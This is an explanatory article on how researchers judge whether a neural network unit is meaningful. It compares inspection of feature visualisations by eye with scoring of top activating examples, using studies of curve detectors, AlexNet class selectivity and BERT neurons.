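# Judging whether a network unit's visualisation is meaningful: inspection by eye and ranking by top activating examples

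## Units, visualisations and the two ways of judging them

Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One long-standing approach is to find out what makes a single component of the network respond, and ask whether it is something a person would recognise, such as a wheel, a curve or the word "blue". Researchers judge whether a component is meaningful in two main ways. Some generate an image that activates the component as strongly as possible, then look at it and decide whether it makes sense. Others run a large collection of real images or texts through the network, keep the few that activate the component most strongly, and score how much they have in common.

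The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. An image that makes a cell fire strongly is called its preferred stimulus. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents the work on artificial networks as a search for preferred stimuli too. The search is easier in an artificial network in one respect, because a researcher can calculate how to change the image to make the unit fire more.

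### Units, activations and layers

A neural network turns an input into an output through stages of arithmetic called layers. A colour photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer combines these into a new set of numbers, the second layer works on the results of the first, and so on, until the last layer of an image classifier gives one number for each possible label. Each number a layer produces comes from a unit and is called that unit's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights, which set how much each number counts in the next layer, but nobody chooses what a particular unit will respond to.

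Most research on judging units has used convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image. Each filter produces a map of numbers, called a channel. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a network whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13, so a single photograph yields 169 numbers per channel. Since one filter produces all 169, it is natural to treat the channel as one unit and reduce its map to a single number, such as the highest value.

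*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how informative a unit's peak activation can be. The network had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and bedrooms, and no training label said "aeroplane". Yet comparing the peak activation of one channel in the last convolutional layer with a fixed threshold separated aeroplane pictures from other pictures with 85.6% accuracy (counting both groups equally).

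A language model's input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit outputs one number for each token.

Papers on this subject use their terms loosely. Nguyen and colleagues use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" may mean a single neuron or a combination of many. Below, "unit" means one neuron or one channel, read as a single number for each input.

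### Making a picture for a unit

Feature visualisation, also known as activation maximisation, produces a synthetic image for a unit. Write a(x) for the unit's activation when the network receives image x. The task is to find

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − R(x) ]

that is, the image for which the activation minus a penalty R is as large as possible. The penalty is high for images that look unnatural and low for those that do not.

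The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, a program computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the activation and how steeply the activation would rise. It then changes all the pixel values slightly in that direction and repeats, without changing the network's weights. The program can apply the penalty by subtracting the penalty's gradient at each step. Yosinski and colleagues instead altered the image directly between steps, for instance by blurring it slightly.

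Without a penalty, the search finds images that excite the unit but that people can't recognise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of a classifier, which the network labels a bell pepper but a person sees as coloured static. An image of 227 by 227 pixels has about 155,000 values to adjust, and the vast majority of possible settings look like nothing recognisable, so many patterns could excite a unit without ever occurring in a photograph. Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, say they do not fully understand why the noise takes the form it does. They suspect it comes from the steps at which a convolutional network skips positions or shrinks its maps, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

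Some penalties discourage extreme pixel values, and others discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Another approach is to shift or rotate the image at random between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. The strongest penalties restrict the search to images that a separate image-generating network can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but as Olah and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator.

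*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) describes the penalty R as an interpretation that must already be in place before the image can make intuitive sense to a viewer. Whether a visualisation is recognisable therefore depends partly on the choice of R. A different R may make more or fewer units look meaningful, even though the network is the same.

### The two procedures

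Inspection by eye, in its simplest form, goes like this:

1. Optimise an image for the unit.
2. Show it to a person.
3. Ask whether it depicts one recognisable thing.
4. Record yes or no.

Ranking by top activating examples (top-k ranking, where k is the number of examples kept) needs a dataset as well as a network:

1. Run every input in the dataset through the network and note the unit's activation for each.
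2. Sort the inputs from highest activation to lowest.
3. Keep the first ten.
4. Score the ten by what they have in common.
5. Do the same for every other unit, then order the units by their scores.

There are two rankings. The first ranks inputs by how strongly they activate a unit, separately for each unit. The second ranks the units by a score, and assigning that score requires a judgement about meaning. Ranking the inputs requires no such judgement and works equally well on a unit that responds to nothing anyone could name, since every unit has ten highest inputs.

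In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) computed one unit's activation on about 10 million image regions and sorted the regions by activation. They then discarded any region that overlapped one with a higher activation, because otherwise the list can fill up with slightly shifted crops of one photograph. They displayed the top remaining regions but did not assign the result a score.

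Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, scored each unit using the 60 images that activated it most. They cropped each image to the region responsible for the activation and showed the results to paid online workers. A worker described the common theme in free text, marked the images that did not fit it, and classified the theme on a range from simple colours to whole scenes. To catch careless work, the researchers added three images to which the unit responded very negatively, and a worker had to reject these before submitting. The unit's score, called precision, was the percentage of the 60 images that fitted the theme, so 48 fitting images would give 80%. Around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, the threshold for including a unit's theme in further analysis.

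A procedure that ends with a ranked list may still involve a person looking at pictures and deciding whether they show one thing. Likewise, a yes-or-no verdict can be based on real examples rather than synthetic ones, as in *Softmax Linear Units*, a study of language models by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). One of the researchers looked at typically 20 snippets of text on which a unit fired heavily, with the firing highlighted in red. After one or two minutes, the researcher marked the unit interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings, and not interpretable otherwise.

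It helps to separate what the judge sees (a synthetic image or real inputs) from what the judge records (yes or no, or a score that can order the units). Studies combine these choices in various ways. The number of examples is also a convention. Ten is common, Nguyen and colleagues report nine as the usual practice, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

### Four meanings of "meaningful"

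Calling a unit meaningful can amount to any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest is coherence, which means that the visualisation, or the set of top examples, looks like one thing to a person. Coherence depends as much on the viewer as on the network, and both procedures test it directly.

A stricter test is whether someone who has seen the picture can predict which new inputs will activate the unit strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) makes this the goal of explaining a unit by its inputs, which means approximating the function from input to activation in terms a human can follow. A coherent picture can fail this test. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they optimised several images together, with a bonus for being different from one another, some had no eyes. The dataset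 images that activated the unit included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. The unit responded mostly to fur texture, so a viewer who trusted the first picture would not have predicted that the spoon would activate it.

A description has coverage if it fits the unit across its whole range of activation, from weak responses to strong ones. A description can predict well and still lack coverage if it is tested only on distinguishing inputs that strongly activate the unit from inputs that do not activate it. Coverage is also harder to establish, partly because weak responses are harder to interpret. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) warns that low activations may lead to ambiguous interpretations.

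The remaining claim is that the unit does a describable job in the network, so that altering its activation changes the output in a way that fits the description. Looking at inputs cannot show this, so researchers have to intervene. The simplest way is ablation, which means forcing the unit to output zero and seeing what the network then does worse. Bau and colleagues found that, of the layer's 512 units, the four whose individual removal most damaged recognition of ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all four removed, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

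Showing that a unit has a role does not establish the other three properties, however. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* objects that such interventions reveal whether a unit matters to a decision, but not whether it encodes the concept assigned to it. If a supposed snow unit responded to any large white surface, removing it could still impair the network's recognition of ski resorts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accordingly require both coverage and role in their example of a unit for "blue". Its activation is large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and manipulating it shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Few units in the literature have been tested this fully.

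Suppose someone runs the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, through a network and sorts them by one unit's activation. The top ten all show dog snouts, so any sensible score would rank the unit near the top. What does this show about the unit?

Coherence, and only for the ten examples. Nobody has yet optimised an image for the unit, and that image might look like something else.

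The ten photographs suggest a hypothesis about what the unit responds to, but they don't test whether it predicts the unit's activations. Every snout in them is on a dog, so the unit might be responding to wet black noses, or to fur around a dark patch. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about a photograph of a bird on a branch, which doesn't settle which of the two the unit responds to. There may also be thousands of snouts that don't activate the unit, and a list of top examples would omit them. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own experiment on text. To test prediction, someone would have to show a judge new images, with and without snouts, and compare the judge's guesses with the activations.

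The ten images are even weaker evidence of coverage, since they are only one in 130,000 of the 1.3 million images. Yosinski and colleagues found a real channel similar to the invented one. Its top nine images indicated dog faces and contained no flowers, but the channel also responded to the flowers on a blanket in another picture. The ten snouts are no evidence of the invented unit's role. Later layers might use the unit heavily or hardly at all, and nobody has switched it off to find out.

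### Polysemantic units, superposition and directions

The channel for dog faces and flowers suggests that some units may have no single subject. A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things; Elhage and colleagues mention one that responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Whether things are unrelated is a human judgement, and they concede that they may have missed some deep commonality between a paw and a car, though they think this explanation is less simple. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that altering the unit's activation affects behaviour connected with each of the things, so looking polysemantic is not enough to meet it.

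Superposition is the hypothesis that polysemantic units exist because a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as redness or the presence of a snout) than it has units, by spreading them over shared units. This can work if each feature is rarely present, because features that share units then seldom interfere with each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a tiny network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, it represented only the two most important. When each was absent nine times in ten, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how far such results apply to real networks. A polysemantic unit also doesn't prove superposition, because, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025)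 notes, the units of a network with random weights may be polysemantic too.

If features do not line up with units, they may line up with directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, and its activation for an input x is

d(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x)

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the layer's n units and the w's are fixed weights. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Since d(x) is again one number per input, a researcher can optimise an image for it, or sort a dataset by it, exactly as for a unit.

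There are infinitely many combinations, so researchers need a way to choose the weights. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a set of components, only a few of which are active at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as mapping tangled activations into a much larger, sparse space. Each direction found this way is called a sparse autoencoder feature. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one thing, where the original units respond to several. They check a feature the same way they check a unit, by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly and asking what they share.

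## What researchers learn by inspecting visualisations by eye

Researchers were judging units by eye long before sparse autoencoders existed. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted "good qualitative interpretations" of what the upper layers of various networks had learned, to complement the usual quantitative comparisons. They used activation maximisation with almost no penalty on unnatural images. According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), they applied it to networks trained on unlabelled images, and work on convolutional networks came later.

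In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus started from photographs instead of noise. For a photograph that activated a unit, they set every other activation in that layer to zero and passed the remaining activation backwards through an approximate inverse of each earlier layer to the pixels. The resulting picture shows which pattern in the photograph produced the activation, so it can't show anything the dataset lacks.

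In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert went back to optimising images from noise, using several techniques to keep them readable. Their appendix has an image for every channel of GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier that later papers call InceptionV1. Most of the inspection described below was done on that network.

### Causes and correlations

Optimising an image takes more work than searching a dataset, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say it separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. In *Feature Visualization*, one unit looks like a baseball detector from its top photographs alone, but its optimised image suggests stripes. Another unit seems to respond to animal faces, but its optimised image points to snouts. A third looks like a cloud detector but may be responding to fluffiness.

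A photograph of a baseball also contains leather, stitching and perhaps grass, whereas optimisation starts from noise, which contains none of them. If the resulting image shows stripes but no ball, stripes were enough to make the unit fire. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) hold in *Zoom In* that feature visualisation establishes a causal link, since everything in the image was added because it made the unit fire more.

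That is strictly true only of an image optimised with no penalty, which nobody can read. With a penalty, some of what the viewer sees is there to satisfy it. *Feature Visualization* accordingly places the methods on a spectrum. Weak penalties avoid misleading correlations but produce images with less connection to real use, while strong ones produce realistic images but risk reintroducing those correlations. Even the bonus for variety, which exposed the dog-fur unit, can make unrelated things such as eyes appear.

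Showing that stripes can make a unit fire also doesn't show that stripes are why it fires on photographs. Similarly, a doctor who taps below a patient's knee and sees the leg kick has found one cause of kicking, but not the usual one. Finding out why the unit fires on photographs requires going back to photographs. Researchers have since tested whether an optimised image helps people spot the cause in a photograph, and a later section gives the results.

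### Ten curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) went back to photographs to study ten units in one early layer of InceptionV1. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They claim that the units respond to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to occur with curves, and that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. They also claim that the units don't detect anything else, and that the ten together cover every orientation.

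Every image the researchers optimised for the units showed a curve, even when the optimisation rewarded variety. For one unit, number 379, they also sampled photographs across its whole range of activation. The strongest activations came from curves much like the one in the optimised image, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or tilted the wrong way. Many of the strongest photographs showed clocks, so anyone who saw only those might have called the unit a clock detector. To find out what had caused the activations, the researchers worked out how much each unit in the previous layer had contributed to an activation, then optimised an image for that combination of units. These images showed that the unit was responding to the curves in the photographs.

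Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. He did this without seeing how strongly each one had activated the unit, and his labels matched the activations well. But the exercise also exposed a problem with coverage. The unit fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly when it does. Strong activations are so rare that, going by his labels, most curves in the dataset fall where the unit fires weakly or not at all. The researchers argued that rare, strong activations should count for more, because they affect later layers more. They gave each level of activation a the weight

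a × p(a)

where p(a) is how often that level occurs. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

The researchers attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. They had some reason to, because when they traced the activations for images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, many of the tracings showed faint curves. By then he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether faint curves were real. The researchers write that in these cases the unit seems to be a superhuman curve detector. That may be true, but anyone who counts every such disagreement as the human's mistake will never find the unit wrong, and the tracings are not an independent check because they are computed from the network.

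Other evidence comes from measuring activations rather than from looking at pictures. The researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve detector and recorded the activations of the others. As one unit stopped firing, the unit for the next orientation began. They also drew curves with chosen radii and orientations, and some of these pushed a unit to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. To test whether the units responded to any shape with the right orientation, the researchers drew sharp corners too. Corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners into arcs.

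In the most demanding test, *Curve Circuits* (2021) compared a hand-built copy of the curve detectors with the originals on drawn curves. The two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. Rohin Shah adds in the Alignment Newsletter that one researcher set the weights, in a network of around 50,000 parameters, without looking at the original. Unlike the original, the copy did not cope with changes of colour and texture.

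The group's study of the weights inside InceptionV1 combines measurement with inspection by eye. The weights that connect a curve detector to cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer form the shape of a curve, and units for circles and spirals in later layers use the curve detector's output. Researchers can read these weights without a visualisation, but they also have to decide what each unit detects, such as curves or circles, and they usually do that by looking at its visualisation.

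Measurements showed that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations, so someone who knows that a unit detects curves will still sometimes predict its activation badly. When the researchers plotted the ten units' responses by angle, they found two large gaps, which units that respond to curves in two orientations help fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that using sparse autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors in the gaps, which were not apparent from examining individual units.

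### Selection, penalties and hindsight

The researchers chose curves partly because they are a favourable case. Artificial curves are easy to generate, and only a few layers separate the units from the input. The researchers say they understood the basics at first glance, and months of work confirmed this. A first glance may not work as well for a unit deep in the network, whose stimulus is harder to draw.

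Researchers usually choose which units to show in a paper. *Feature Visualization* includes a figure of random directions and notes that the researchers hand-picked them for interpretability, but a reader can't tell how many unpromising directions they left out. The paper reports only that random directions often seem interpretable, at a lower rate than single units do. Publishing an image for every channel, as the appendix does, partly solves the selection problem, but somebody still has to count how many of the images make sense. A later experiment compared hand-picked units with random ones.

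Researchers have adjusted their visualisation methods until people could recognise more of the images. Yosinski and colleagues introduced new penalties because earlier versions of the method produced less recognisable images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert changed how their program searches, and preferred the new images because they "seem a lot better". This is a sensible way to design a tool, but it makes a recognisable image weaker evidence that the visualisation is meaningful.

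Viewers can also find a theme after the fact. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls the subjectivity of interpretation a major limitation of visualisation, and notes that the people inspecting the images typically invented the method. *Curve Detectors* offers a unit in the next layer as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. The unit seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it had confusing extra responses at two other angles. After looking at photographs, the researchers decided that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explained the extra responses. This second description may well be right, but they arrived at it after seeing the responses it explains. A fair test would check a new prediction, such as that the unit responds to a tilted hoop with no cup beneath it.

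*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other. A viewer could easily mistake them for boundary detectors, because backgrounds are often out of focus and the units therefore often fire at the edge of an object. They also fire where the amount of detail changes without a boundary. The researchers then measured the response with artificial patterns, as they had for curves.

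### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, think the deeper problem is that researchers look at the picture and investigate no further. An evocative image can give viewers a strong sense that they understand a unit, whether or not that understanding is accurate. Viewers may unintentionally pick favourable examples, and may see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test. They also argue that visualisations make it tempting to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network.

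An example from Ferenc Huszár shows how a picture can misrepresent a unit. Suppose a unit responds to static, in which every pixel takes a random shade scattered around mid-grey. The most likely shade for any one pixel is mid-grey, so a program searching for the ideal example may produce a plain grey square, even though real static almost never looks like one.

Leavitt and Morcos also cite evidence that a unit with a clear meaning may matter little to the network. One well-known unit in a language model tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but when other researchers ablated it, the network detected sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained image networks with a penalty on class selectivity, which is how much a unit's response varies between classes of image. The networks still worked with much less selectivity, and some performed better. This result is weaker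 evidence against the importance of units like the curve detectors, because a unit can be meaningful without favouring any class, as curves appear in clocks, cups and wheels.

They recommend stating hypotheses that could fail, and show how by improving a bad one. Nobody can refute the claim that selective units are the "foundation" of how a network functions, because nobody has said what that means. The claim that selective units exist can be refuted, but finding a few explains little. A better hypothesis is that ablating them will reduce accuracy. An even better one predicts the size of the drop and is tested against a competing hypothesis. For example, if single units matter, ablating curve detectors should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the units are. If the network relies more on directions spread over many units, removing those directions should reduce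 accuracy more.

The curve research meets part of this standard. Tests with drawn curves could have refuted its claims about what the units respond to, but none of its four main claims predicts what the network would do worse without those units.

Olah and colleagues had defended qualitative work a few months earlier in *Zoom In*. They admit that interpretability researchers have no shared way of evaluating results, with some wanting benchmarks and others user studies. They suggest instead studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, and making claims about it that could prove false. For example, someone who understands how a group of units works together should be able to predict the effect of changing the weights between them. To critics who find the work too qualitative, they reply that the discovery of cells was qualitative too. Microscopes had existed for about fifty years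 without catching on in science before Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he saw through one.

The history of cell biology is a good argument for starting with inspection by eye but not relying on it alone. Olah and colleagues recall three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept that cells are the basic unit of living things and that each is a distinct entity, but his idea that they form much as crystals do was badly wrong. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, so they are not far from Olah and colleagues on this point. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) revisits Leavitt and Morcos's criticism and concludes that causal research on networks now more often states hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. A properly testable claim would still need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable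 effects, and clear criteria for success or failure.

### Does the network treat a visualisation like a photograph?

If a visualisation shows what a unit responds to in photographs, the network should process it much as it processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used units in the last layer because each corresponds to one label, so what it should detect is already known.

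The researchers gave the network two images at a time and, for each layer, computed the rank correlation between the two sets of activations. The correlation is high when the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. They then rescaled the results so that a score of 1 means a visualisation for "cat" is as similar to photographs of cats as those photographs are to one another, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of other things are.

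The score was roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. They would accept a mismatch in the earliest layers, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. But they object to the mismatch in the middle layers, where a good visualisation should activate the same units for object parts as a photograph does.

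The conclusion is broader than the experiment, which covered only one network, one way of making visualisations, and units in the last layer. The optimised image for a curve detector, which is only a few layers from the input, might score better. A low score also doesn't prove that a picture shows the wrong thing. An image full of cats' eyes could be a fair guide to what the "cat" unit responds to, yet activate the earlier layers in a pattern that no photograph would produce. But the result does undermine the idea that one can learn how the network processes a photograph of a cat by following a visualisation through it.

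Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead.

### When a visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable

Their theorem concerns what a viewer could infer from a perfect visualisation. Treat a unit as a function f that gives every possible image x an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and the two activations, f_max and f_min. From these the viewer must predict f(x) for new images, using any rule at all. One rule is to ignore the pictures and always guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2. This guess is never wrong by more than

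(f_max − f_min)/2

According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any rule, another possible unit has exactly the same visualisation, and the rule's worst error on that unit is at least that large. This holds even if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained on data in the usual way, or that its activation never falls when an input value rises.

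For example, a unit's activation might climb from 0 to 1 as the brightness of its only input, a single pixel, goes from 0 to 1. The viewer knows the activation at both ends but not whether it rises sharply at the start or stays low until the very end. At a brightness of 0.5, the activation could be close to 0 or close to 1, so the safest guess is halfway between.

A second theorem deals with the easier task of telling whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Again, success is not guaranteed for neural networks in general. Knowing a limit on how steeply the activation can change helps, but only if the limit is low. To predict accurately, the viewer needs much stronger knowledge, such as that the activation is the same for every image or is a straight-line function of a single input, and no interesting unit in an image network is that simple.

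These worst-case results prove that a misleading unit could exist for any visualisation, but not that trained networks contain many such units. They also assume a viewer who has only the two extreme images and knows little else about the unit, whereas *Curve Detectors* used drawn curves, the network's weights and photographs from the whole range of activation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other methods, including real examples from the dataset. They warn that even this combination may not be reliable.

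## What the top-ranked examples show and what they leave out

When researchers set real examples beside a visualisation, they usually choose the ones that activate the unit most. These are ordinary photographs or sentences, so no penalty or image generator has shaped them. Researchers can also count how many of the examples fit a description and use the counts to rank thousands of units.

### From top examples to a score

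The usual score is a proportion:

score = (number of the top k examples that fit) / k

There are two ways to decide which examples fit a pattern. If the dataset has labels, a program can find the most common label among the top k examples and count how many carry it. This gives the same result every time, but it misses any pattern that nobody has labelled. The other way is to ask a person what the examples have in common, then count the ones that fit that description.

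Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge each unit's top 60 images (k = 60), and a unit passed if more than 75% of them, meaning at least 46, fit a common theme. To decide how much of each photograph to show the workers, they made about 5,000 copies of it, covered a small patch in a different place on each copy, and measured how much the activation changed. They then compared two networks of the same design, one trained to name objects and the other to name scenes such as bedrooms. Among the units that passed, the scene network had more object units than the object network, even though nobody had labelled the objects in its training photographs.

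The workers named each theme after seeing the 60 images, then scored it on the same 60. A vaguer theme can earn a higher score, because a worker who writes "animal" can keep a photograph that a worker who writes "dog" has to strike out.

A small k also makes the ranking of units crude. With ten examples, a unit can get only 11 possible scores, and all units that score 100% tie for first place, even if they respond very differently to lower-ranked examples.

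### A perfect top ten

Imagine a collection of 50,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show a bicycle. A unit fires strongly on 2,000 photographs, and 600 of those show a bicycle. All of its top ten do, so it scores 100%. The full counts are:

| | Bicycle | No bicycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires strongly | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Unit does not fire strongly | 400 | 47,600 | 48,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

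Only 30% of the strong firings (600 of 2,000) fit the description "bicycle", and the unit catches 60% of the bicycles (600 of 1,000). The correlation between two yes-or-no variables, whether the unit fires strongly and whether the photograph shows a bicycle, takes both kinds of error into account. It is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. Write a for strong firings on bicycles, b for strong firings on other things, c for missed bicycles and d for all the remaining photographs. Then

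r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

= (600 × 47,600 − 1,400 × 400) / √(2,000 × 48,000 × 1,000 × 49,000)

≈ 0.41

The ten photographs behind the perfect score make up 0.02% of the collection and 0.5% of the strong firings.

If the top ten were a random draw from the strong firings, the chance of getting ten bicycles would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. A top ten made up entirely of bicycles is therefore good evidence that bicycles cluster at the top of the unit's range. But a unit that fired on all 1,000 bicycles and nothing else would also have ten bicycles at the top, so the top ten alone can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of unit.

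Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. The description "bicycle" correctly predicts whether the unit fires strongly for 96.4% of the photographs, but always guessing that it doesn't would be right for 96%.

### Several measures of the same units

Real units can behave like the invented one. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on AlexNet, an early network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded the activations of about 5,200 units in the last three layers before the output, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

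For the top-example score they kept k = 60 but used class labels instead of workers, so a unit's score was the share of its top 60 that belonged to the commonest class. They also calculated each unit's class selectivity from its mean activations:

selectivity = (mean for class − mean for rest) / (mean for class + mean for rest)

By these two measures, the network contained many specialised units. In the last hidden layer, 14 of the 2,239 units tested had a top-example score above 90%, and 1,487 had a selectivity above 0.9.

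The other measures came from signal detection, which deals with hits, misses and false alarms. No unit passed the strictest test, which requires every photograph of a class to activate the unit more than any photograph outside the class does. A less strict measure is the share of the class's photographs that activate the unit more than every photograph outside the class does. The highest share for any unit was 8%. That unit had a top-example score of 97% for monarch butterflies, yet 92% of the monarch photographs activated it less than at least one photograph of something else did.

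The researchers examined another monarch unit in detail. Of its top 60 photographs, 59 show monarchs, but the dataset contains 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 include only 5% of them. The others are scattered over the whole range of activation, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold for a "strong" activation catches more monarchs but also lets in other things. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest informedness, defined as

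informedness = (share of the class above the threshold) + (share of everything else below it) − 1

The unit's informedness was 0.82 out of a possible 1, but the paper reports that more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold did not show monarchs.

That figure is so high in large part because monarchs are rare, at about one photograph in 580. Even if a threshold let in every monarch and only 1% of the other photographs, about 85% of the photographs above it would not be monarchs. Gale and colleagues call their figure a false-alarm rate, but that term usually means the share of non-monarch photographs that pass the threshold. Given this unit's informedness, that share can't be more than about 18%. So the unit separates monarchs from most other photographs fairly well, but anyone who relied on it to find monarchs would nearly always be wrong.

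They acknowledge that how good a unit must be to count as a detector is a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit should have more hits than either misses or false alarms. At its threshold, the invented bicycle unit meets the first half of this standard, with 600 hits and 400 misses, but fails the second because it has 1,400 false alarms.

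Class labels limit what these results can show. A unit that responded to orange and black patterns would fire on monarchs and on many other things, which would all count against it. Gale and colleagues accept that their monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. Their evidence is strong against the unit being a monarch detector, but much weaker against it detecting some other feature.

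The two generous measures also often gave conflicting results, and their correlation across units was only 0.38. The hidden unit with the highest selectivity, 0.94, had at most 11 photographs of any one class in its top 100. Another unit was almost equally selective for maypoles (0.813) and chainsaws (0.808), but the most common class among its top photographs was orangutans. Selectivity can mislead because many photographs produce no activation. A unit that fired on only one photograph would have a perfect selectivity of 1 for that photograph's class.

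Gale and colleagues tested inspection by eye on the same network. They used an image generator to make 100 images for each unit and showed them in a grid. Five or six paid volunteers looked at each grid and decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. If the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, the right answer was no.

| Layer | Units for which at least 80% of viewers said yes | Of these, share where the object named matched the class of the top photograph |
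|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| Next layer | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output layer (one unit per class) | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The figures for hidden layers are low partly because viewers were asked about objects, so a curve detector would have counted as a no. The match rates for hidden layers also rest on few units, only 11 (4.3%) of the 256 in the convolutional layer. Still, when viewers agreed about a synthetic image, their answer was a poor guide to what the unit's top photograph would show. For one unit, every viewer saw an object in the synthetic images, and the shared answer was dogs. Its top photograph did show a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

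Top examples can also hide a real association. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit that an automated labelling method scored highest as a bus detector had no photographs labelled as buses among its top 100. Yet its mean activation was 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for everything else. Some of the top photographs may have contained unlabelled buses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label.

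### The same neuron in different datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, kept the network and method the same and changed the dataset. BERT is a language model that can represent a sentence as 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through it: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

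For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear idea of what the neuron does and no reason to doubt it.

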